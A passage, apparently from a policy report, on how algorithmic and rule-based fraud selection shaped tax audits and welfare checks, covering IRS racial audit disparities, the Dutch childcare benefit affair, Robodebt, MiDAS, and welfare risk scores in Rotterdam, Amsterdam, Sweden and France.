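The prediction target can also change how often an agency audits different racial groups, even if the model has no information about race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) inferred taxpayers' race from first names, surnames and census areas of 600 to 3,000 people, because the IRS does not record it. They used about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and 780,000 audits.

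The method starts from the share of the population that is Black, about 12 percent, and updates it with each piece of information. Suppose a first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, a surname is three times as common, and Black people are four times as likely to live in the taxpayer's area. The odds that the taxpayer is Black are then

(0.12 / 0.88) × 2 × 3 × 4 ≈ 3.3,

or a probability of about 77 percent. Multiplying the three factors assumes that names and location are independent among people of the same race, which is not quite true.

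The researchers then estimated the audit gap in two ways. The first method weighted each taxpayer by the probability of being Black, which underestimates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than other people with the same names and neighbourhoods. The second measured how audit rates rise with that probability, which overestimates the gap if names and neighbourhoods are linked to audits for other reasons, such as income. In North Carolina, the researchers compared the results with the race that about 2.5 million taxpayers had given when registering to vote. Each method erred in the expected direction, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

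By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The lower estimate corresponds to audit rates of 1.24 and 0.43 percent. In the main calculation by Elzayn and colleagues, around 70 percent of the gap came from the difference in audit rates between Black EITC claimants, at about 3 percent, and other EITC claimants, at about 1 percent. Other ways of dividing up the gap put this share between 32 and 83 percent. Researchers had previously suggested that the gap arose because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits its claimants heavily, but more frequent claiming explained only about a fifth of the gap in the main calculation.

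### Overclaimed credits or unpaid tax

Black claimants had higher audit rates even among people who had underreported similar amounts of tax. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used data from random audits to simulate other ways of selecting EITC claimants for audit, keeping the overall audit rate at 1.45 percent. The table gives the lower estimates of the gap in audit rates.

| How claimants are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
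|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

A model that predicts overclaimed credits reproduces most of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers, while one that predicts all unpaid tax reverses it. Credit overclaims often involve a child who does not meet the rules, and these errors are more common on Black taxpayers' returns. One likely reason is that an unmarried person who helps to support a partner's child cannot claim that child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. The people who owe the most unpaid tax are business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. An overclaim cannot exceed the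 maximum credit, which was $6,143 in 2014, but hidden income has no such limit.

About 90 percent of the returns each model selected contained underreported tax, so the hit rate would not distinguish the models. But the average underreported amount was $10,164 for the model that predicted total unpaid tax and $5,952 for the one that predicted credit overclaims.

Prediction errors widened the gap, which was larger when selection used the model's predicted overclaims than when it used the true amounts. The IRS uses birth records to check who can claim a child, and those records are more likely to lack information about the father when the taxpayer is Black.

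In an earlier version of the study, Elzayn and colleagues (2023) also listed minimising the no-change rate among the policies that raise audit rates for Black taxpayers. In the later version, they found that the racial gap in audit rates did not depend much on whether a model predicted the presence or the size of a credit overclaim. For EITC claimants, the type of error mattered more. Black and colleagues' finding about income therefore does not carry over directly to race.

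Changing the target would be expensive because EITC returns with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 percent of the simulated audits. Auditing one of these returns costs about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The extra tax found would still exceed the extra cost.

### What the no-change rate counts

TIGTA's May 2025 report on AI selection models criticised the high no-change rates of the IRS's existing selection methods, especially for companies and partnerships. TIGTA could not yet judge the newer models for companies and large partnerships, because they had not produced usable results. Under one older method of selecting corporate returns, nearly half of the audits closed between fiscal years 2015 and 2018 led to no change. Some of the more recent rates may fall as more audits close, because audits that find nothing tend to finish first.

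An audit can end with no change to the tax owed even when the return was wrong. A large partnership can have thousands of partners and several layers of other partnerships, and TIGTA notes that the IRS finds it hard to trace transactions to the person who owes the tax. A model trained on these audits could learn to classify complicated partnerships as compliant because auditors could not trace their transactions.

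Unanswered mail audits create the opposite problem. GAO found that the IRS counts them as changes, which lowers the no-change rate without confirming any error. IRS officials said their research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond, so using past results to plan audits could lead the IRS to audit Black taxpayers more.

The IRS commissioner told Congress in February 2024 that AI could reduce no-change audits, which end with no change to the tax owed. But in a pilot, the agency's model for individual returns increased both no-change audits and the tax found per audit hour. When TIGTA reported, the agency had not decided whether to use the model. That choice depends on which measure the agency values more, and neither includes taxpayers' later compliance.

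### What the IRS changed

In September 2023 the IRS (2023) told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that its own research had confirmed the general findings on race. It then cut the number of EITC audits it started from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). If the IRS had kept selecting returns the same way, this cut would have halved the percentage-point gap in audit rates between Black claimants and others, but Black claimants would still have been audited about three times as often.

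The agency also began using a new scoring model for EITC returns in 2024 and planned two machine-learning pilots. One tests a model that could replace the existing selection rules. The other, which began in August 2024, looks for false business expenses on returns that claim refundable credits, a focus that Elzayn and colleagues' results would suggest. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the racial gap. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of the taxpayers it audits every year. A Treasury advisory group, the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), called the changes promising but said it had been unable to assess them thoroughly.

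The IRS does not appear to have published results from either pilot, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. In July 2026 GAO still listed all six of its recommendations on EITC selection as open, including one to calculate the no-change rate without unanswered audits. However, its last progress notes were from January 2025. The IRS has paid the data company Palantir $1.8 million under a case selection contract to test three AI models, according to a Tax Notes report cited by Money. In March 2026 GAO found that the IRS had no process to ensure that its AI investments contribute to agency-wide goals.

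### What high earners have to fear

The main argument that accurate selection deters evasion requires the chance of an audit to rise with the amount a person hides. A model that predicts only whether there is an error weakens this argument. A business owner who hides $500 and one who hides $20,000 have both made an error, so the model is not trained to score the second higher. Someone who already expects a high score can then hide more with little extra risk of an audit.

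Ranking by yield per hour also lets people lower their risk of audit by making their returns slow to audit. A business owner could route income through several partnerships, or become known for contesting every assessment. Elzayn and colleagues warn that avoiding audits of taxpayers who are likely to contest them could create perverse incentives.

High earners' risk of being audited has already fallen. Black and colleagues cite figures showing that the IRS audited about 8 percent of people earning $1 million to $5 million in 2010 and 2.2 percent in 2016. Between 2010 and 2019, the agency lost 25 to 40 percent of the examiners who do in-person audits, but only 15 percent of those who do mail audits. GAO points out that the IRS still generally audited higher-income taxpayers at higher rates than lower-income ones between tax years 2010 and 2019. The IRS had planned to raise the audit rate for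 large partnerships from 0.1 percent in tax year 2019 to 1 percent in 2026, but TIGTA considers this unlikely after the budget cuts.

Even a small rise in evasion among high earners could cancel the gain from switching to quicker audits. Suppose the office with 250 hours has 1,000 returns of each kind. If it switches from ten audits of business owners to 250 mail audits, it finds $15,000 more, but the business owners' audit rate drops from 1 percent to zero. If the share of them who evade then rises from 30 to 31 percent, the ten new evaders cost $200,000. The switch would then break even only if the error rate among credit claimants fell from 60 to about 11 percent.

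Black and colleagues did not study deterrence, and nobody appears to have measured how high earners respond when a model moves audits away from them. If high earners do not notice the change, the office keeps its extra $15,000. If errors among credit claimants fall, part of the fall could come from people who are entitled to the credit but stop claiming it, as may have happened after the IRS's mail audits.

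## Mass wrongful accusations in the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan

A false positive does limited harm if an official checks the case properly and any penalty fits the error. Agencies in the Netherlands, Australia and the US state of Michigan failed on both counts, and together they wrongly pursued hundreds of thousands of people. Only the Dutch agency used a machine-learned model, and much of the harm there came from decisions that officials made without it. The Australian and Michigan systems applied fixed rules, so they offer little evidence about how well a learned model selects people, but they show what can happen to people after any system selects them.

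### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

Dutch parents who pay for childcare can claim an allowance from the benefits department of the tax administration. The allowance covers between a third and 96 percent of the cost, and parents with the lowest incomes get the most. When parliament created the system, it left out a clause for hardship cases. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, the cabinet reasoned that the department had to work like a machine because it made so many payments.

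In 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits, and the government promised tougher checks. The department used a risk classification model to select suspect applications. The model learned from past correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. Officials then checked the selected applications by hand.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so two parents with the same income and childcare could get different risk scores if only one of them was Dutch. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the department had used nationality in an improper and discriminatory way, at least from March 2016 to October 2018. Using nationality this way would be discrimination even if it had raised the hit rate. The tax office also admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because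 they had dual nationality, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*.

Other parents came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. In 2013 the tax administration set up a team called CAF to pursue people who organised fraud. When CAF suspected an agency, the benefits department often stopped payments to all of its clients and demanded proof that they were entitled to the money. Officials assumed that 80 percent of the clients were in the wrong, but they had no data to support this figure.

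In the CAF 11 case, the department decided in April 2014 to stop payments to about 302 parents. Officials themselves assumed that about 60 of them were innocent. Investigators did not visit the agency's office until late May, and they later concluded that there was no evidence of fraud there. By then, managers had also decided to use CAF's files for risk selection, so an unproven suspicion about an agency could lead to further checks on its clients.

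The tax administration also kept a secret list of suspected fraudsters. The 2020 inquiry's remit did not include such blacklists, but DutchNews reports that officials shared details of people they had labelled as fraudsters with other government departments. A parent could therefore face suspicion in one department because of an unproven claim in another, and had little chance of correcting the entry because the list was secret.

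The "all or nothing" repayment rule turned small mistakes into large debts. If a signature was missing or a parent had not paid their full share of the childcare costs, the department reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and a low-income parent is entitled to 90 percent, or €10,800. The parent should pay the other €1,200 but pays only €1,000. Because of that €200 shortfall, the parent owes €10,800. A richer parent entitled to a third of the cost would owe €4,000 for the same mistake.

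The law did not require this rule. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the department to judge each case on its merits, though he called the strict approach arguable. In December 2012 the responsible minister agreed to ask one group of parents only for their missing contributions. Two days later the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld full repayment in a related case, and the minister dropped the plan. The court kept this position until October 2019.

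Parents whom officials judged guilty of malice or gross negligence could not get a personal repayment plan. Officials rejected about two thirds of requests on these grounds, often because a parent had reported late that childcare had stopped. These parents had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments, which would be €450 a month for the low-income parent in the example. If they could not pay, the authorities could seize their car or force them to sell their home.

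The affair affected tens of thousands of parents. According to DutchNews, social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. The 2020 inquiry concluded that the administration, parliament and the courts had breached basic principles of the rule of law. A second parliamentary inquiry reached similar conclusions in 2024 and warned that another scandal could happen at any moment.

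Compensation has been slow and error-prone. Kiddie.nl's *At least 20,000 parents received wrongful compensation in childcare benefit scandal* (2026), which relays an investigation by the newspaper NRC, reports that at least 20,000 parents received money they were not entitled to while other victims were still waiting.

Very little is known about how the affair changed parents' later behaviour. *‘Unprecedented injustice’*, by Hummel, Yerkes and Bal, surveyed Dutch parents about how accessible they found childcare benefits, but a survey at a single point in time cannot show whether the affair had deterred them from claiming. Trends in claims would also be hard to interpret. The department refused benefits to accused parents while their appeals were pending, so some claims disappeared without parents choosing to stop claiming. The social affairs minister of the time also testified that claims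 were already falling in 2013 because parents had lost their jobs in the recession. The Dutch surveys and experiments on non-take-up come closer to measuring fear of having to repay benefits, but they did not compare parents before and after the affair.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australians on income support must report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers, however, give the tax office a total that may cover a whole year. Before 2015, the Department of Human Services reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies between the two sets of records each year. An official looked through the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

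Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the department instead planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. If a person gave no explanation for the difference or only confirmed the employer's total, the system, which used no machine learning, divided the total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. For the remaining 13 fortnights of the year, the worker earns nothing and correctly receives the full A$500 each fortnight.

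| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

A 10 percent penalty brings the demand to A$6,435, although the worker reported everything correctly. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have irregular work. In a 2014 test, before the scheme began, just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts officials calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

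People then had to disprove the debt, which was hard, according to the overview by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme (reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). The department could ask about income from five years earlier, though it told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online. It also wrote to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilot about 60 percent of people did not respond. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

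Matthew Thompson, a casual newspaper photographer in Hobart, received two letters in 2018 about benefits from 2012 to 2015. InDaily's *Robodebt victim made to ‘feel like a criminal’* (2023) reports that the letters wrongly said he owed A$11,000 and that finding his old payslips took a lot of time.

The department defended the scheme by saying that about 80 percent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics treated this as a hit rate and replied that it meant an error rate of 20 percent. The true error rate was higher, because many of the debts, like many IRS adjustments by mail, existed only because someone had failed to answer.

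Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Its lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might not be consistent with the law, and tribunal members later rejected it in individual cases. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, just before the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not prove a debt.

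The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that the scheme had made many people feel like criminals, though welfare fraud was minuscule. Victims told the Commission they were afraid when notices arrived and debt collectors contacted them, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. In its first recommendation, the Commission asked the benefits agency to avoid language and conduct that add to the stigma and shame of needing support (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

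These first-hand accounts are strong evidence of suffering, but they cannot show how many other people avoided claiming. People in Simonse's experiments gave up a benefit after a correct reclaim, so false reclaims probably had a similar effect in Australia, though no one appears to have measured it.

The government refunded the money it had recovered and cancelled the unpaid debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from 2021. People who choose a fixed payment will get A$1,000 or A$1,750. Those who ask for an individual assessment may get more but may have to wait until July 2028.

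### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The state wanted to reduce fraud, work more efficiently and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan (2024). MiDAS used fixed rules to search for suspicious claims, and until August 2015 it could issue a finding of fraud without an official reviewing the case. It also searched six years of old claims, so some of the accused had to account for benefits they had received as early as 2007.

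Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that, in the state's full review, the agency reversed 85 percent of the 62,784 fraud findings MiDAS had produced against 49,910 people. Many accounts give a higher error rate of 93 percent. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) attributes that rate to an initial review of more than 50,000 cases, while InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* says it applied to findings that no human had reviewed. The second account fits better with the full review's lower figure. A reversed fraud finding does not always mean that the payment was correct, because someone can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

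MiDAS may not have been a bad way to choose whom to check. Fifteen percent of its findings survived Michigan's review, close to the 16 percent of flags that were correct in the earlier example of a useful model for finding rare fraud. It is impossible to tell whether MiDAS did better than random selection without knowing how common fraud was among all claimants. Even if it did, an official still had to find out which suspects, about one in seven, had committed fraud.

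The agency instead imposed large fines automatically and took money from people's wages and tax refunds. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged both the lack of human review and the automatic fines. An earlier Bridge Michigan report described a woman who declared bankruptcy and an electrician whose wife cried before Christmas after the agency demanded $13,000.

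A federal lawsuit led to a 2017 settlement in which the agency agreed to review fraud findings. The agency also said it would keep delaying collection while people appealed. In addition to the refunds from its review, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, and a judge gave final approval in early 2024. Four people who had sued the contractors behind the system settled for $180,000. No study appears to have examined whether the accused claimed unemployment benefits the next time they lost a job, or whether other workers became more reluctant to claim.

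### Selection, proof and penalty

The three scandals combine failures that need different remedies. An agency can choose the wrong people, treat their selection as proof of wrongdoing, or impose penalties out of proportion to the error.

| | Choosing the wrong people | Treating selection as proof | Disproportionate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Nationality in the risk model, suspicion of all of an agency's clients | Payments stopped before officials had examined individual cases | A year's allowance reclaimed for a small error |
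| Australia | Mismatches that irregular work can cause | Averaged income treated as a debt unless the person disproved it | A 10 percent penalty on debts that often did not exist |
| Michigan | Mostly people whose fraud findings the state later reversed | Fraud findings with no human check | Large automatic fines |

A more accurate model would select fewer honest people, but those it still selected by mistake would be no better protected.

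The failures also affect deterrence differently. Let q be the chance that the agency selects someone, w the chance that it then penalises them, and L the amount they lose. If the subscript c stands for a cheat and h for an honest claimant, the threat of a penalty gives people an incentive to be honest worth

L(q_c·w_c − q_h·w_h).

The second product matters because people gain nothing from honesty if the agency penalises them anyway. Multiplying it by L gives the expected cost of claiming honestly.

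Suppose the loss is €5,000, and a good model selects 20 percent of cheats and 4 percent of honest claimants, while a useless one selects 20 percent of both. Officials who check carefully penalise 80 percent of the selected cheats and 5 percent of the selected honest claimants, whereas officials who treat selection as proof penalise everyone selected.

| Selection and process | Cheat's expected loss | Honest claimant's expected loss | Incentive to be honest |
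|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful checks | €800 | €10 | €790 |
| Good model, selection as proof | €1,000 | €200 | €800 |
| Useless model, careful checks | €800 | €50 | €750 |
| Useless model, selection as proof | €1,000 | €1,000 | €0 |

With a good model, skipping the careful checks strengthens the incentive by only €10 but makes an honest claim 20 times as risky. With a useless model, careful checks preserve nearly all of the incentive, but the agency has to examine a fifth of all claimants, which takes far more staff time. Without those checks, the incentive disappears. Robodebt nearly removed the incentive for casual workers, since accurate reporting did not protect them from a debt.

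Tripling the loss to €15,000 would triple every figure in the table. With a good model and no careful checks, the incentive to be honest would rise to €2,400, but an honest claimant would expect to lose €600. Anyone whose benefit was worth less than that would be better off not claiming. Harsh penalties can therefore deter honest claims as well as fraud.

Robodebt could only influence what Australians did after the letters and news reports began. When they reported their income in 2012, few of them could have known how the government would later recalculate it.

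Robodebt and MiDAS also left false records that could be used to train later models. A model trained on Robodebt debts would learn that people with irregular work often owe money, and one trained on MiDAS findings would learn to repeat its accusations. Both could score well when tested against the same false labels. The Dutch model learned from earlier decisions about which applications were correct. If those decisions treated applications with missing signatures as incorrect, the model would have learned to flag poor paperwork as well as fraud.

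### Savings without evidence of deterrence

Australia's government said it launched Robodebt to "detect, investigate and deter" suspected fraud and non-compliance, according to The New Daily (2023). But neither the government nor the inquiry into it appears to have measured whether the scheme led anyone to report income more accurately. The same is true of the Dutch inquiries and of Michigan's review, which established how many accusations were wrong. In all three places, officials justified the systems largely by the money they expected to save or recover.

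The Dutch benefits department received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to earn it back by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. Its former director testified that the ministries wanted their money back through applications that had not led to payments. A wrongly refused application could therefore look like a saving. To meet the target, the department also moved staff in late 2018 from handling objections, where mistakes could be corrected, to doing checks. It then postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks.

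Robodebt fell far short of its promised savings. In 2015 the government expected the package that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering debts from the mismatches. This forecast assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches concealed hundreds of thousands of debts, although the 20,000 cases officials already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money. The promised savings eventually rose to A$4.7 billion. According to AAP, the scheme delivered A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The settlement approved in 2026 could nearly double that loss. The Royal Commission recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such forecasts. This would make the forecasts easier to challenge but would not show whether people's behaviour had changed.

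The Australian department could quite easily have measured how its letters affected reported earnings and benefit claims. From September 2016 it sent about 20,000 letters a week, and people still on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight. If it had sent the letters in random order, it could have compared the earnings reported by people who had received one with those reported by people still waiting, and counted how many in each group stopped claiming while still entitled to support. The comparison would have been most reliable in the first three months, because by December 2016 the news was widely reporting false debts, and people who had not yet received a letter had reason to be afraid too.

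## Fraud scores in European welfare agencies

Several European welfare agencies, unlike those in Australia and Michigan, have scored claimants with models trained on past cases, as the Dutch benefits department did before the childcare benefit affair. Journalists, supervisors and the agencies themselves have tested some of these models. They checked whom the models selected and how often the models were right, but did not follow claimants afterwards, so the tests provide only indirect evidence about deterrence.

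### Why random selection is the right comparison

As with MiDAS, a hit rate means little unless it is compared with the hit rate of random checks. If 20 percent of claims contain an irregularity, a model with a hit rate of 20 percent does no better than random selection.

Such a model is also worse than a lottery because it can keep checking the same people. Suppose an agency checks a tenth of its claimants every year. Over five years, a lottery would check 41 percent of them at least once, and nobody could be sure of escaping. A useless score based on traits that rarely change, such as birthplace or education, would check much the same tenth every year. The other 90 percent, including most of the cheats, would have little to fear, and the agency's checks would find no more fraud than the lottery's.

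Because of the selective labels problem, past investigations are a poor substitute for random checks. A model can look accurate on past investigations and still do badly when it scores everyone.

### Rotterdam

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Some had to send in bank statements, and others received home visits. The city gave the model and its code to journalists, and accidentally included training data in a file of charts. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues used this material to test the model in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

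The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees to produce a score between 0 and 1. Each tree sorted people using up to nine questions and corrected errors made by earlier trees.

Rotterdam's evaluation found the model only 50 percent more accurate than random selection. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed its performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing", a harsher judgment than the city's figure supports. Random checks found some irregularity in about 21 percent of cases. If the model's hit rate was one and a half times as high, 1,000 checks would have found about 315 irregular cases instead of 210.

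That is better than a lottery, but it gives people little reason to report accurately. On these figures, the chance of being checked in a given year was 5 percent for someone with an irregularity and 2.9 percent for someone without one. A lottery would have given everyone a 3.3 percent chance.

To isolate the effect of personal traits, Braun and colleagues changed selected traits in every record and scored the records again. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. The model flagged more than five times as many people when every record was given the profile of a migrant mother as when every record was given that of a single Dutch man. In the calculation above, having an irregularity made a check only 1.7 times as likely. The comparison is rough, because some of the invented profiles may be unrealistic, but it suggests that a claimant's circumstances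 could affect the risk of a check more than honesty did.

Braun and colleagues did not have the investigation results for each person, so they could not test whether the groups with higher scores had more irregularities. But the training data gave the model little basis for some of its predictions. Age was the model's most important input, and younger people got higher scores, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880. The selective labels problem also applies here, because some of the data came from investigations of whole groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

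Rotterdam changed the model's inputs four times and suspended the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias. It later said it was developing a more transparent replacement but would not share the details.

### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failings with Smart Check, a model that selected new welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. The model used 15 inputs, none of which directly stated gender or ethnic background, according to Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation that tested it with the city's help. Any application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

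The city trained the model on past investigations. Officials had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. Before launching the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The first version wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western nationalities.

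Whether a model looks biased depends on the measure, as the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants illustrate.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share flagged among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

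Amsterdam's model was much more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong than Dutch ones, but its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. If groups differ in how often they need investigating, an imperfect model cannot generally equalise all these measures at once. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of mistaken investigations.

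It did this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Cases worth investigating counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less otherwise. It reversed these weights for cases not worth investigating. In the next test, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

From June to August 2023 the city used the new version on all incoming applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, and they found problems about as often as when caseworkers chose the applications. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the new biases. Some of the reversal may be due to chance, since the pilot lasted only three months.

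Amsterdam announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the model. Accounts of the reasons differ. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) attributes the decision to the remaining biases. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen metrics and says the city council's concerns ended the pilot. A council representing benefit claimants had raised similar objections earlier. Lighthouse gives a less favourable account, based on counts supplied by the city. By those counts, the model failed to reduce investigations, one of its main aims.

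The pilot could not show whether either the model or the caseworkers did better than a lottery. The model replaced the caseworkers completely, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The city could have learned much more by randomly assigning each application to the model, the caseworkers or a lottery.

### Sweden replaces random checks with a risk score

Swedish parents can claim compensation when they stay home with a sick child. Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, used to select claims for checking mainly at random, then ask employers and preschools whether the parent had been off work and the child absent. It introduced risk-based selection in 2014. *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (Arnek and Lovén, 2018), a report by two of the agency's analysts, describes what happened to the number of checks.

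| Year | Random checks | Risk-based checks | Share of applications checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 93,150 | 0 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 9,628 | 18,690 | 0.8% |
| 2017 | 1,065 | 18,525 | 0.5% |

When the government abolished a requirement for signed absence certificates at the end of 2012, the plan was to check about 5 percent of applications at random, or nearly 200,000 a year. The share of claimants who had at least one application checked fell from about 10 percent in 2013 to 1 percent in 2017. Arnek and Lovén conclude that doing fewer random checks probably weakened their preventive effect.

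They did not measure that effect, and trends in claims do not show whether it occurred. The average number of days claimed per parent rose by almost 10 percent between 2012 and 2017. But most of the increase came between 2012 and 2013, before risk-based selection began and while the agency was doing more random checks. The end of the certificates and a new mobile app that made claiming easier are more likely explanations.

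The risk score seems to have found more errors than random selection, but by less than the agency's headline figures suggest. Officials found errors in 31 to 35 percent of randomly checked applications between 2015 and 2017, and for 64 to 70 percent of the people selected by risk score between 2014 and 2017. The risk-based figure counts people, and until late 2016 the agency checked an average of about five applications per person. If a third of applications contain an error and errors are independent, five random applications will include at least one error 87 percent of the time. Errors probably cluster among certain parents, which would lower that figure, but the two hit rates are still not comparable.

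The amount of money saved per application is a fairer measure. In 2017, random checks prevented about 500 Swedish kronor in wrong payments per application, compared with 1,400 kronor for risk-based checks. Some of the difference may arise because the score selected people who claimed more days, but the model was probably much better than random selection at saving money.

### Who was wrongly selected in Sweden

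The remaining random checks also made it possible to test the model for bias. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results of 1,047 random and 5,082 model-selected investigations from 2017. The agency refused to reveal the model's inputs, so the journalists could not tell why the model had selected particular people.

| Group and comparison | Likelihood of selection | Likelihood of selection without a mistake | Share of selections that were correct |
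|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below the median, compared with above | 3.0 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times |

Among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background, no degree or a low income faced a much higher risk of investigation. The agency could argue that its suspicions of people in these groups were right slightly more often than its suspicions of others. It cannot argue this for women, because they made no more mistakes than men in the random sample and the model was less accurate when it selected them.

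The model would have passed the fairness test that the agency later designed. A group fails the test's first step if its share of the selected people is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse calculated that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass.

The agency also had weak evidence of intent. To estimate fraud, it took a random sample of applications and treated errors of two or more wrongly claimed days as deliberate, although nobody had investigated whether they were. By that rule, almost a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a threshold of four days, the share would have been about 6 percent.

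Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into Försäkringskassan's machine-learned profile in June 2025. Försäkringskassan replied in September that it had stopped using the profile just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case for that reason in November, without deciding whether the model had been lawful.

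The agency still uses risk-based selection elsewhere. Since October 2025 it has used a rule-based profile to find people who may have worked while receiving sickness benefit. Försäkringskassan's *Redovisning av plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026) sets out how it would evaluate this profile for the government by November 2026. The plan covers the hit rate, the money recovered or not paid out, and the cost of the checks. Although the stated purpose is to prevent wrong payments, the plan does not measure whether people report their work more accurately.

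### Disputed scores in France, Denmark and Britain

France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf, gives each claimant a risk score and uses it to target checks. In 2023, campaigners published the code of older versions, in which low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood raised the score. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to overturn Cnaf's refusal to stop the scoring. Ten more joined in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group and one of the original 15, reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that an internal Cnaf study from 2025 recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects.

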